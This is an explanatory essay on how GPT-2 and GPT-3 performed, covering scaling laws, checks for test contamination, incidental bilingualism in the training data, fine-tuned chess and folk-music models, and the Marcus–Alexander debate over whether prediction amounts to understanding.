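The researchers attributed the difference between the two directions to GPT-2's strong model of English. An example from their appendix fits this explanation. The original French means that a man's free hernia operation would allow him to work again. In GPT-2's translation, "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel". The English is almost fluent, but the meaning is wrong. The model apparently recognised some of the French words and built a plausible sentence around them.

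Natural Questions is a dataset of questions people typed into Google. GPT-2 had no access to a search engine, so it could answer only from information stored in its parameters, and its answers had to match the reference answers exactly. It got 4.1% right. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

GPT-2's probabilities gave some indication of when it was right. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it got 63.1% right. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct, including that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*. Its mistakes included naming California as the largest state by land mass and Janet Yellen as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve. Yellen had been the chair, so that mistake looks like the shortcut from the reading test, answering a "who" question with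 any relevant name.

Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes, and that there were undoubtedly many useful tasks on which it was no better than random. A year later, Brown and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on GPT-2, called its results far inferior to those of fine-tuned models. They cited its scores of 4% on Natural Questions and 55 on CoQA, the latter by then more than 35 points behind the best system.

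### What size changed

Since GPT-2 had three smaller versions, the researchers could check whether the scores depended on scale. Here are some results for all four models, using the corrected sizes.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, with filter | Children's Book Test, names | Children's Book Test, common nouns | WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 45.99% | 83.4% | 87.65% | 37.50 |
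| 355 million | 55.48% | 87.1% | 92.35% | 26.37 |
| 774 million | 60.12% | 88.0% | 93.45% | 22.05 |
| 1,558 million | 63.24% | 89.05% | 93.30% | 17.48 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model has to choose which of ten candidates is the word missing from a passage. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers had kept Wikipedia out of the training data. Only the largest model beat the previous record on WikiText-103, which was a perplexity of 18.3.

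Radford and colleagues describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that every doubling in model size adds about the same amount to the score. This is only roughly true. On LAMBADA, the gain per doubling was about six points between the two smallest models, four between the middle two and three between the two largest. On common nouns, the second-largest model did slightly better than the largest, but both were within three points of the human score of 96%, so there was little room to improve. The researchers wrote that their results were much noisier than those of an earlier study of scaling.

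Nothing in the table looks like a jump, though Natural Questions comes closest. A program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question ("who", "where" and so on) scores 1.0% on it. The smallest model did no better, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. The researchers concluded that on question answering and translation, language models "only begin to outperform trivial baselines when they ...".

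This comes close to the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. But the rise was from under 1% to about 4%, and four model sizes are too few to show whether the rise was steep.

In the February 2019 announcement, OpenAI reasoned that tasks like translation and summarising are part of predicting text in general, so scores on them should keep rising with more computing power and more data. OpenAI predicted general improvement but didn't specify which new abilities would appear or how large a model would have to be.

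### Had GPT-2 already read the answers?

GPT-2's training data, WebText, contained 8 million web pages, and some of the test questions might have been among them. Radford and colleagues checked by comparing every run of eight words in WebText with the tests, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For the standard language-modelling datasets, an average of 3.2% of the eight-word runs in the test sections also appeared in WebText. The datasets' own training sections overlapped with their test sections more, by 5.9% on average, so systems trained on those sections had at least as much of an advantage from overlap.

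Overlap between the tests and WebText made little difference to the scores. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ten of the Winograd schemas shared some wording with WebText, but only one appeared on a page that gave away the answer. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those, which added between half a point and one point to its overall result. The CoQA questions could not have been in WebText, because the dataset came out after the cut-off date for links. WebText contained the whole of *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books in the Children's Book Test, so the researchers reported results on a different set of passages.

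GPT-2 could memorise text that appeared often enough in its training data. The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in WebText, and when the researchers gave the model the first sentence and a half, it produced the rest. But its loss on held-out WebText pages was close to its loss on the training pages, and both losses fell as the model got larger. A model that relied mainly on memory would have done much better on the training pages than on the held-out ones.

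This check catches only identical wording, so it would miss a page that discussed a Winograd schema in other words. Radford and colleagues recommended looser matching. Overlap is expected for trivia, because a model can't work out who wrote a book from general principles. The answer must have been somewhere in the training text, and the test measures how much of that text the model retained.

### Where the French came from

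Radford and colleagues called only one result surprising, GPT-2's translation from French, because they had filtered pages in other languages out of WebText. They ran a language detector over WebText and found about 10 MB of French, or one part in 4,000. Earlier researchers who had trained systems to translate without pairs of translated sentences typically used about 500 times as much French.

Some of this French came with a translation. On one page, someone who hates the word "perfume" finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'". A news story quotes a Canadian election candidate in French, adds "which translates as" and gives the English. Another page explains that "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" means "Patented without government warranty". A filter that removes foreign-language pages keeps all of these because each page is mostly English. They also fit the researchers' hypothesis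 well, since a phrase like "which translates as" identifies the task, as McCann's written instruction does.

The researchers' hypothesis already implied that a large model would learn to translate if its training text contained examples of translation, but they thought they had removed those examples. The ability surprised them mainly because they didn't know everything that was in their data, which is a more ordinary kind of surprise than a model doing something nobody can explain.

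Still, a handful of examples can't prove that GPT-2 learned to translate from them. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without such passages, as researchers later did with other models.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, first ran a language classifier over every line of OpenWebText. They found an estimated 18.6 million tokens in other languages, compared with 6.4 billion in English. The foreign text included 3.4 million tokens of Spanish, 3.1 million of German and 2.5 million of French. The French total is in the same range as OpenAI's 10 MB. They then read 200 of the lines marked as foreign. Of these, 175 were entirely in another language, 18 were classifier mistakes and only two contained a translation.

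Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested several supposedly English-only models on other languages. They found that one of them, RoBERTa, was better at labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in languages that made up more of its training data. They concluded that such models are not truly zero-shot in other languages. But the finding was a correlation, and the test did not involve translation.

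Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked at translation directly in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They studied the phenomenon, which they called incidental bilingualism, in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They used a program to label the language of each token in PaLM's training data and find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then turned the sentences in those passages into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and paired sentences from different languages whose lists were similar.

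Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translated pair, but PaLM's training set is so large that this came to more than 30 million pairs. To check their quality, Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

They then built smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and removed one kind of text after another from the training data, adding other text to keep the total amount the same. The BLEU scores below are for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

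| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up 0.5% of the training examples, but the 1-billion-parameter model lost more than half of its score without them. The 8-billion-parameter model lost less than a tenth. Even when trained on supposedly English-only text, it scored 17.3, although only for languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the filters missed some non-English text, and that the larger model made better use of this text and of the similarities between languages that share a script. They claim only that bilingual text partly explains how smaller models translate.

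GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, is much closer in size to the smaller of these two models, so the translations in WebText probably mattered a good deal. The comparison is loose, though, because PaLM's training data contained far more non-English text than GPT-2's did.

In the same study, Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's data for the labels that people put in front of translations, and found both "French:" and "Français:". Researchers normally used the English label to test models. When Briakou and colleagues switched the full PaLM to labels in the target language, its translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on a 100-point measure of how many short runs of letters they share with a human translation. Most of the gain came from writing in the correct language, which PaLM did 69% of the time with English labels and 97% with the others. When the prompt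 included five solved examples, the choice of label made no difference. A zero-shot test may therefore underestimate an untrained ability if its prompt is unlike the demonstrations in the training text.

*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) calls incidental bilingualism "a prevailing hypothesis" about how language models come to translate. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing all bilingual documents from a model's training data reduced its BLEU translation scores by 56%. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by less than 10%, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning in several languages hardly changed. Putting back only the documents with translations largely restored the BLEU scores. It seems that a model can learn to use two languages from separate texts, but learns to translate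 between them mostly from documents that contain translations.

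## What did users and critics make of GPT-2?

Most people knew GPT-2 through its writing rather than its test scores. In February 2019 OpenAI published samples from the full model but released only a much smaller version. Over the next year or so, hobbyists got GPT-2 to produce poems, folk tunes and chess moves. AI Dungeon 2, a text-adventure game that ran on it, was earning $16,000 a month by the time Gary Marcus wrote about GPT-2 in The Gradient. Admirers thought that a program that predicts text might learn almost anything. Critics typed in questions a child could answer and got nonsense back. Both groups had real evidence, but some of it came from hand-picked samples and some from copies of GPT-2 that had been trained further for one purpose.

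### Unicorns and orcs

The best-known sample is a news story about a herd of unicorns in the Andes that speak perfect English. A person wrote the first two sentences, and GPT-2 added nine paragraphs, including quotes from a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI labelled the story "machine-written, 10 tries", so it was presumably the best of ten. Choosing the best makes a big difference, because a program that writes a good story one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one good story in ten tries. *The Economist* also chose among GPT-2's answers when it "interviewed" the model in December 2019. According to Marcus, the magazine left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed.

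Even a hand-picked sample can prove incoherent when read slowly. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, pointed out that the scientist in the unicorn story names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, though "Ovid" has nothing to do with horns, and that the next sentence gives them four horns. The story also suggests that unicorns first arose when a human met a unicorn, which requires a unicorn to exist already. People who skim tend to miss these errors because the tone and topic are right.

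Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, saw the same pattern in a sample that starts with Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs. Alexander (2019) noted in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* that GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and a magic ring, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and gave the heroes a victory and some speeches. However, Gimli was "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it", and the number of rings kept changing.

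Alexander compared this to dreaming. He favours the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. When we are awake, the senses correct these predictions, but in sleep they run on unchecked, much as GPT-2's do once the prompt has ended. He also offered a more mundane explanation, that keeping a story consistent is the hardest part of prediction and so the first thing a weak predictor gets wrong. If weak prediction is the cause, inconsistencies such as the multiplying rings should disappear as models improve, whereas if the cause is a lack of outside correction, even better models should go on writing dreamlike text.

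### Folk tunes and chess

Alexander drew a bigger conclusion in another 2019 post, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". As he summed it up in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), GPT-2 was a general pattern-recognition program that happened to take in and put out text, not just an essay generator. To predict a story about orcs, a model has to learn something about orcs as well as grammar. Nothing in the training procedure is specific to stories, so the same procedure should work on any pattern that people can write as a string of symbols. A few of Alexander's readers and friends set out to test how well it would work, which the argument left open.

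Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry and got lines like "Fair is the Lake, and bright the wood". He then tried music. Folk musicians often write tunes in ABC notation, which uses letters for notes, so a whole tune fits in a few lines of text. *GPT-2 Folk Music* (2019) describes how Branwen trained the smallest GPT-2 on 48,064 pieces from a folk music website, and eventually on 205,304 different pieces from two sites.

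Branwen liked the results. Bob Sturm, who had trained a recurrent network on tunes from the first website a few years earlier, looked at five of the model's early tunes and judged two plausible. The model had copied all five titles from its training data, but Sturm found little copying in the tunes themselves. Further training lowered the loss, but at around 0.09 the output overlapped heavily with existing pieces, so Branwen went back to a version with a loss of about 0.13. The loss on tunes kept out of training, the usual check for memorising, was still falling and so did not reveal the copying. This may be because the website has several versions of many tunes, so a model that has memorised one version will also do well on another.

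Branwen's results with music bear directly on Alexander's argument. He had hoped that GPT-2's training on English would help it with music, for instance by giving it some idea of how a jig differs from a waltz. He concluded that this training was "largely useless" for music and that a smaller network would probably have done about as well. He thought GPT-2 was better than the older recurrent networks at repeating a theme and bringing a tune to an end, but he credited the transformer design for this. So the tunes are evidence that the method works on music, but they provide almost no evidence about what GPT-2 had learned from the web.

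Alexander suggested chess. Millions of games exist in written form, with moves such as "e2e4", and within a week Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a GPT-2 that played. It received only the list of moves so far, with no direct information about where the pieces stood. Alexander, by his own account a poor player, beat it in 26 moves. His opening resembled a standard one, and GPT-2 replied with a queen move that often gives check to the white king. But Alexander's queen was on the king's usual square, and it took GPT-2's queen. A reader added that the program was only predicting how the game would continue, rather than choosing moves to win. If the opponent blunders, the most likely continuation may be another blunder.

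Noever, Ciolino and Kalin did this on a larger scale in *The Chess Transformer* (2020). They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2.8 million games and had it write new ones. The new games averaged 67 moves, close to the 73 in one of their collections of real games, and many began with recognisable openings. When a generated game listed the players' ratings, the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the time. But about 10% of the moves were illegal, and the program that let people play against the model had to filter them out.

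One of the games Noever and colleagues print follows a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for five moves. On move nine a white rook captures a pawn it cannot reach, and White then delivers checkmate on both move 28 and move 29. They also found that the model played well early in live games and worse later. A model that had mostly memorised openings would probably play this way, but so would one that kept track of the pieces unreliably. They never measured its playing strength, and they raised the objection that a much simpler statistical program might string together enough moves to fool a casual observer.

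The same researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on professional games of Go. In *The Go Transformer* (2020), Ciolino, Noever and Kalin say that GPT-2's original training text probably contained nothing in the notation they used. If so, whatever ability the model had at Go came from the fine-tuning.

Alexander asked how impressed people should be that "the same AI can write poems, compose music, and play chess" when nobody had designed it to. He was describing separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. As a reader of his post objected, the chess copy had trained on more games than anyone will ever see, so chess was an ability it had been trained in. The surprise was that Presser got passable openings within a week without writing a chess program, by applying a procedure meant for web pages to chess games.

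### Trophies, cookies and the language of Delphi

Marcus tried the released model without fine-tuning it. In his essay in The Gradient, he treats GPT-2 as a test of an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, who include Noam Chomsky and Marcus himself, think that people can learn language and make sense of the world only because they are born with some structure for doing so. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, think that these abilities come almost entirely from experience. GPT-2 started with no grammar and no notion of objects, time or cause. If it could really converse and reason, that would be strong evidence against nativism.

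Marcus conceded that GPT-2 was almost always grammatical, kept to the subject and characters it was given, and handled typing errors well. When the speaker in a prompt grew up in Athens and the prompt ended with "I speak fluent", GPT-2 continued with "Greek". It also gave the right languages for Rome and Shanghai.

Marcus then tested GPT-2 on counting. When his prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, its answer was "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When he first posted failures like these, Facebook's chief AI scientist attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. So Marcus tried other subjects. GPT-2 gave the correct local language for only one of five smaller or less obvious places, Figueres. It gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. When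 the prompt stated that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, GPT-2 repeated that A is bigger than B instead of completing the inference that A is bigger than C.

Marcus also reports that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he presented in December 2019. The essay gives no score for humans or for random guessing, so the number is hard to interpret. The prompts are better evidence because readers can see what went wrong.

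Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". People often understand words they didn't expect, as Shakespeare's audience did when he compared someone to a summer's day. Marcus argued that understanding the trophy sentence means working out what is now on the table, which is different from predicting that a number comes next, and harder.

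The Shakespeare example shows that someone can understand without predicting well. Sutskever had claimed the converse, that perfect prediction is enough for understanding, which the example doesn't refute. The trophy sentence arguably supports his claim. A rough predictor only has to give high probability to numbers in general, but a perfect one would have to put most of its probability on "three", which requires getting the total right. GPT-2 was far from perfect, though, and sums, like translations, are too rare on the web for mistakes in them to raise the average loss much. Marcus's prompts showed how far GPT-2 was from perfect prediction, but not whether a perfect predictor would understand anything.

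His verdict on nativism is open to a different objection. GPT-2 failed at facts and reasoning but succeeded at grammar, where Chomsky had thought inborn structure most necessary. Either training had given the network something that functions like grammatical rules, or a program can write fluent English without them. Either would be an important discovery about language. Marcus was well placed to accept the first, since he had argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that some networks implement rules without their builders realising it. A nativist can still point out that GPT-2 needed vastly more language than any child hears, so children may learn differently.

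### What a wrong answer proves

Hand-picked samples make a model look better than it is, and failed prompts can make it look worse. Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that gets a question wrong may lack the knowledge, or the wording may have led it to continue the text in some other way.

That line gives successes a little too much credit. Marcus ran the same prompt three times, telling GPT-2 that Delphi is in Greece and asking which language a man from Delphi most likely spoke. The answers were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Someone who ran the prompt once and got "Greek" would have been too impressed. Since GPT-2 picks its words partly by chance, a single continuation is weak evidence either way. A better test would compare the probabilities of "Greek" and the alternatives, as Trinh and Le had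 done with ambiguous pronouns.

The online essay *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* borrows from teachers the distinction between knowing something and understanding it. Pupils who understand an idea can define it, summarise it and answer questions about it in their own words. The essay argues that GPT-2 passes many such tests when given a suitable prompt, such as one that includes a few answers in the right form.

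A reader of the essay replied that GPT-2 still couldn't reason with whatever understanding it had, citing a passage in which it supported recycling because recycling does nothing for the environment, then opposed it for the same reason. People who can define and summarise an idea can usually reason about it too, so teachers can rely on definitions and summaries to test understanding. GPT-2 could often define and summarise an idea without being able to reason about it, so these tests are less reliable for language models.

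### Marcus's questions, two years later

In June 2022 Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, on nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He kept Marcus's wording and also tried a similar question for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added the published ones by hand. The table shows the results as he marked them in *My Bet* (2022).

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Newer GPT-3 | Mark |
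|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies and another | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates, one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | Right |
| Where keys left in a pub are now | A tower in England | "In my purse" | Wrong |
| What remains when all the water leaves a broken bottle | Drops of beer | A third of a litre | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You get sick of it | You probably die | Right |
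| Dropping an anvil on your foot | Cramp | Bleeding | Unclear |
| Language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek | Right |
| Language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish | Unclear |
| Language of someone from Hamburg | English | German | Right |

That makes between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strict one is. (The speaker from Hamburg went on to deny being a native speaker of German, which a stricter marker might have held against it.)

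Alexander thought Marcus's prompts were to blame for some of the remaining mistakes. Hardly anyone from New Jersey announces, in English, that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible continuation. When he prompted the model instead for the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it produced "English". He also got a correct answer about the keys, but only on the second rewording. This is good evidence that the model could produce the right answer, though trying prompts until one works is also a kind of hand-picking.

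Alexander then repeated the exercise with six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. He predicted that whatever failures Marcus found next would probably disappear in a year or two too.

In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Marcus conceded that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed this to more data about how people use words, and said the models still lacked "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and his co-author, Ernest Davis, would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he expected the same.

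The full title of Alexander's first post is "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but his test can't show that size caused the improvement. In his reply, Marcus brings up InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. If Alexander used that version, some of the improvement may have come from the fine-tuning, which would help most with questions where the model has to treat the prompt as a request for an answer.

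Alexander's better argument was that a mistake is poor evidence that a program lacks understanding if correcting it wouldn't change the critic's mind. He admitted that fixing a program's mistakes doesn't make it intelligent. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords, would still understand nothing if someone patched it to stop saying hello in the middle of a conversation. So, he argued, that mistake was never the reason for thinking ELIZA lacked understanding. Likewise, if Marcus would deny that GPT-2 understood even after it learned to count trophies, its miscounting was poor evidence for his view.

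He also gave the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. On 15 prompts that is a difference of one or two answers, and he tested only one child. He argued that nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she has no model of the world. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether pattern-matching, given a large enough network, turns into the kind of world model Marcus had in mind. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

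Marcus wrote in 2020 that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis "has failed" so far, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later results are strong evidence against his case for other approaches, because models first trained to predict text, with no built-in grammar, went on to answer most of his questions. The results are weaker evidence against his nativism, because developers now add so much further training that current models no longer show clearly what text prediction alone can teach.

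His claim that prediction isn't understanding is also still in dispute, though the examples have changed. In 2020 Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and "just has a larger database". *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) challenges a similar comparison between language models and Wikipedia. Wikipedia can't think, however large it gets, but it also can't diagnose patients, translate languages or do homework, and language models can. That is a good reason to stop calling language models databases, but a sceptic could accept it and still deny that they understand what they write.

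## What did scaling laws and GPT-3 add?

Alexander and Marcus argued about the effects of size using a few dozen prompts. OpenAI had already measured those effects far more thoroughly in two papers from 2020. The January paper on scaling laws found that a model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model grows. The GPT-3 paper, published in May, found that some abilities do not improve as smoothly. On one arithmetic test, the seven smaller models each scored less than 9%, while the largest scored 80%.

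### A formula for the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on an enlarged version of WebText and measured their loss on pages kept out of training. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The researchers also varied the network's shape, the length of text it could use at once, and the amount of text it processed between parameter updates.

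When a model had plenty of data and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters, $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant of about 88 trillion, which depends on how the model splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. $N$ excludes the parameters that encode tokens and positions, because the trend is clearer without them. The formula is a power law, so multiplying $N$ by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion whatever the starting size. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. A model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

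Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Each law holds only if nothing else is in short supply, so a huge model with little training text soon stops improving.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Although the models had trained only on web pages, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with their loss on web pages. The results for computing power had one conspicuous bump, where the networks went from one layer to two. Two layers is also the minimum for induction heads, which researchers later linked to in-context learning.

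Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the laws held, and called those for model size and computing power "especially mysterious". They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its individual molecules. The equations also contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, where the law for computing power starts to predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. The researchers therefore expected their predictions to fail at or before that point, though they thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, had about a sixth of that many parameters.

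Kaplan and colleagues had a formula for a model's loss, but they wrote that someone still had to check whether a lower loss made models better at useful tasks. Quoting Anderson's phrase "more is different", they wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Their example was an economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which new technologies lie behind it. The paper that established the smooth curves had therefore already raised the puzzle that researchers argued about for years afterwards.

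Gwern Branwen gave an example of how this could happen in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote in response to GPT-3. If a model writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", any reader will notice the mistake, even though "he" and "she" differ by only one letter. Branwen estimated that always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, so a model can learn a skill without a visible change in its loss curve.

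### Learning from the prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and had nearly the same design. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. Since the amount of data was the same, differences between the models come mainly from the number of parameters and the extra computation that larger models need. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in computation.

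The GPT-2 researchers had put solved examples in some prompts and not in others. Brown and colleagues instead tested each model in three ways: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with one solved example; and few-shot, with as many examples as would fit in the model's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. They thought zero-shot tests could be unfairly hard, since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know what to put in it.

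The table shows how much the examples helped the largest model.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| French to English | 21.2 BLEU | 33.7 BLEU | 39.2 BLEU |
| Winograd schemas | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
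| Recovering a word spelled backwards | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Larger models generally gained more from the examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to give the last word of a passage, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The examples had blanks to fill in, so a model that followed the pattern could work out that the answer was a single word at the end of a sentence. The GPT-2 researchers had needed a word filter to provide a similar clue.

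Across 42 tests, the average few-shot score rose faster with model size than the average zero-shot score. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and the pattern had exceptions. On TriviaQA, examples in the prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 16 points but the largest model's by only 7, because the largest model already did well without them.

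The biggest change since GPT-2 was the role of examples in the prompt. Radford and colleagues had used them mainly to show GPT-2 what form an answer should take. Brown and colleagues made what a model could do with examples their main result and put it in their title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

But "learners" may be misleading, because the researchers didn't know whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had already learned in training. They thought this probably varied by task. GPT-3 can't have learned French from 64 pairs of sentences, so it must have learned the language in training, where 7% of the text was not in English. It is more likely to have learned from the examples how to remove the symbols from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", since it could rarely do so without them and such text is rare on the web.

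Brown and colleagues also tried invented words. They told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it produced a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other". This is a more elaborate version of Elman's experiment with "zog". Elman's network placed its new word in the right group, and GPT-3 also gave its word a past tense, though a slightly odd one.

### The jump in arithmetic

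To test arithmetic, Brown and colleagues wrote programs that generated ten sets of 2,000 random problems. Few-shot prompts contained 50 solved problems in the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124", followed by a new question. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly right. Here are the few-shot results for addition.

| Parameters | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
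| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

On three-digit addition, GPT-3's score stayed below 1% from the smallest model to the sixth, which was about fifty times as large. It then rose to 8.4% at 13 billion parameters and 80.4% at 175 billion. None of GPT-2's curves had shown a jump like this. By Kaplan's formula, that last increase in size should lower the loss by only about 18%.

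The table doesn't show exactly how steep the rise was, because it includes no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If Brown and colleagues had trained several in that range, they might have found a sudden leap or a fairly steady climb. The result also depends on the prompt. With one example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% on three-digit addition and 73.0% on two-digit addition, so the extra examples lowered its scores and made the final jump larger.

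The researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit problems, written with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests a faulty calculation rather than a gap in a memorised table.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 could answer sums it had never read, but not that it had learned the general method. Its accuracy fell to 25.5% on four-digit sums and 9.3% on five-digit ones. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what models can do, reports that arithmetic scores correlate strongly with how often the numbers in a problem occur in text. A model may therefore do better with familiar numbers even if it has never read the particular sum. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language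 Models* (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B, a later and much smaller model from Google, on sums of up to nine digits. The researchers expected a model that did well at arithmetic to have learned general rules, but found that this one had not.

Arithmetic ability depends on scale in models trained on ordinary text, but a much smaller model can learn to add if it is trained to do so directly. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on sums with the numbers split into digits. It did very well on four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 usually got wrong. GPT-3 had difficulty partly because its tokens split long numbers at unpredictable places.

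Some other abilities barely appeared at any size. None of the eight models could turn "stcejbo" back into "objects", even with 100 examples, perhaps partly because they process chunks of words rather than letters. GPT-3 also scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, when judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller models stayed at about the 33% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 reached 40.2% on the hardest set of questions. Most other scores, including those for translation and trivia, rose fairly smoothly. The loss curve did not show which tests would follow which pattern.

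GPT-3's scores might have been too high if its training data had included the test questions. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they rescored the models without any question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. Most results hardly changed. They found 132 of the Winograd schemas in the training data, but leaving out the overlapping questions lowered the Winograd score only slightly.

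### New abilities, or a bigger GPT-2?

Branwen had expected the benefits of size to start running out by about 100 billion parameters. Because of GPT-3, he came to accept what *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

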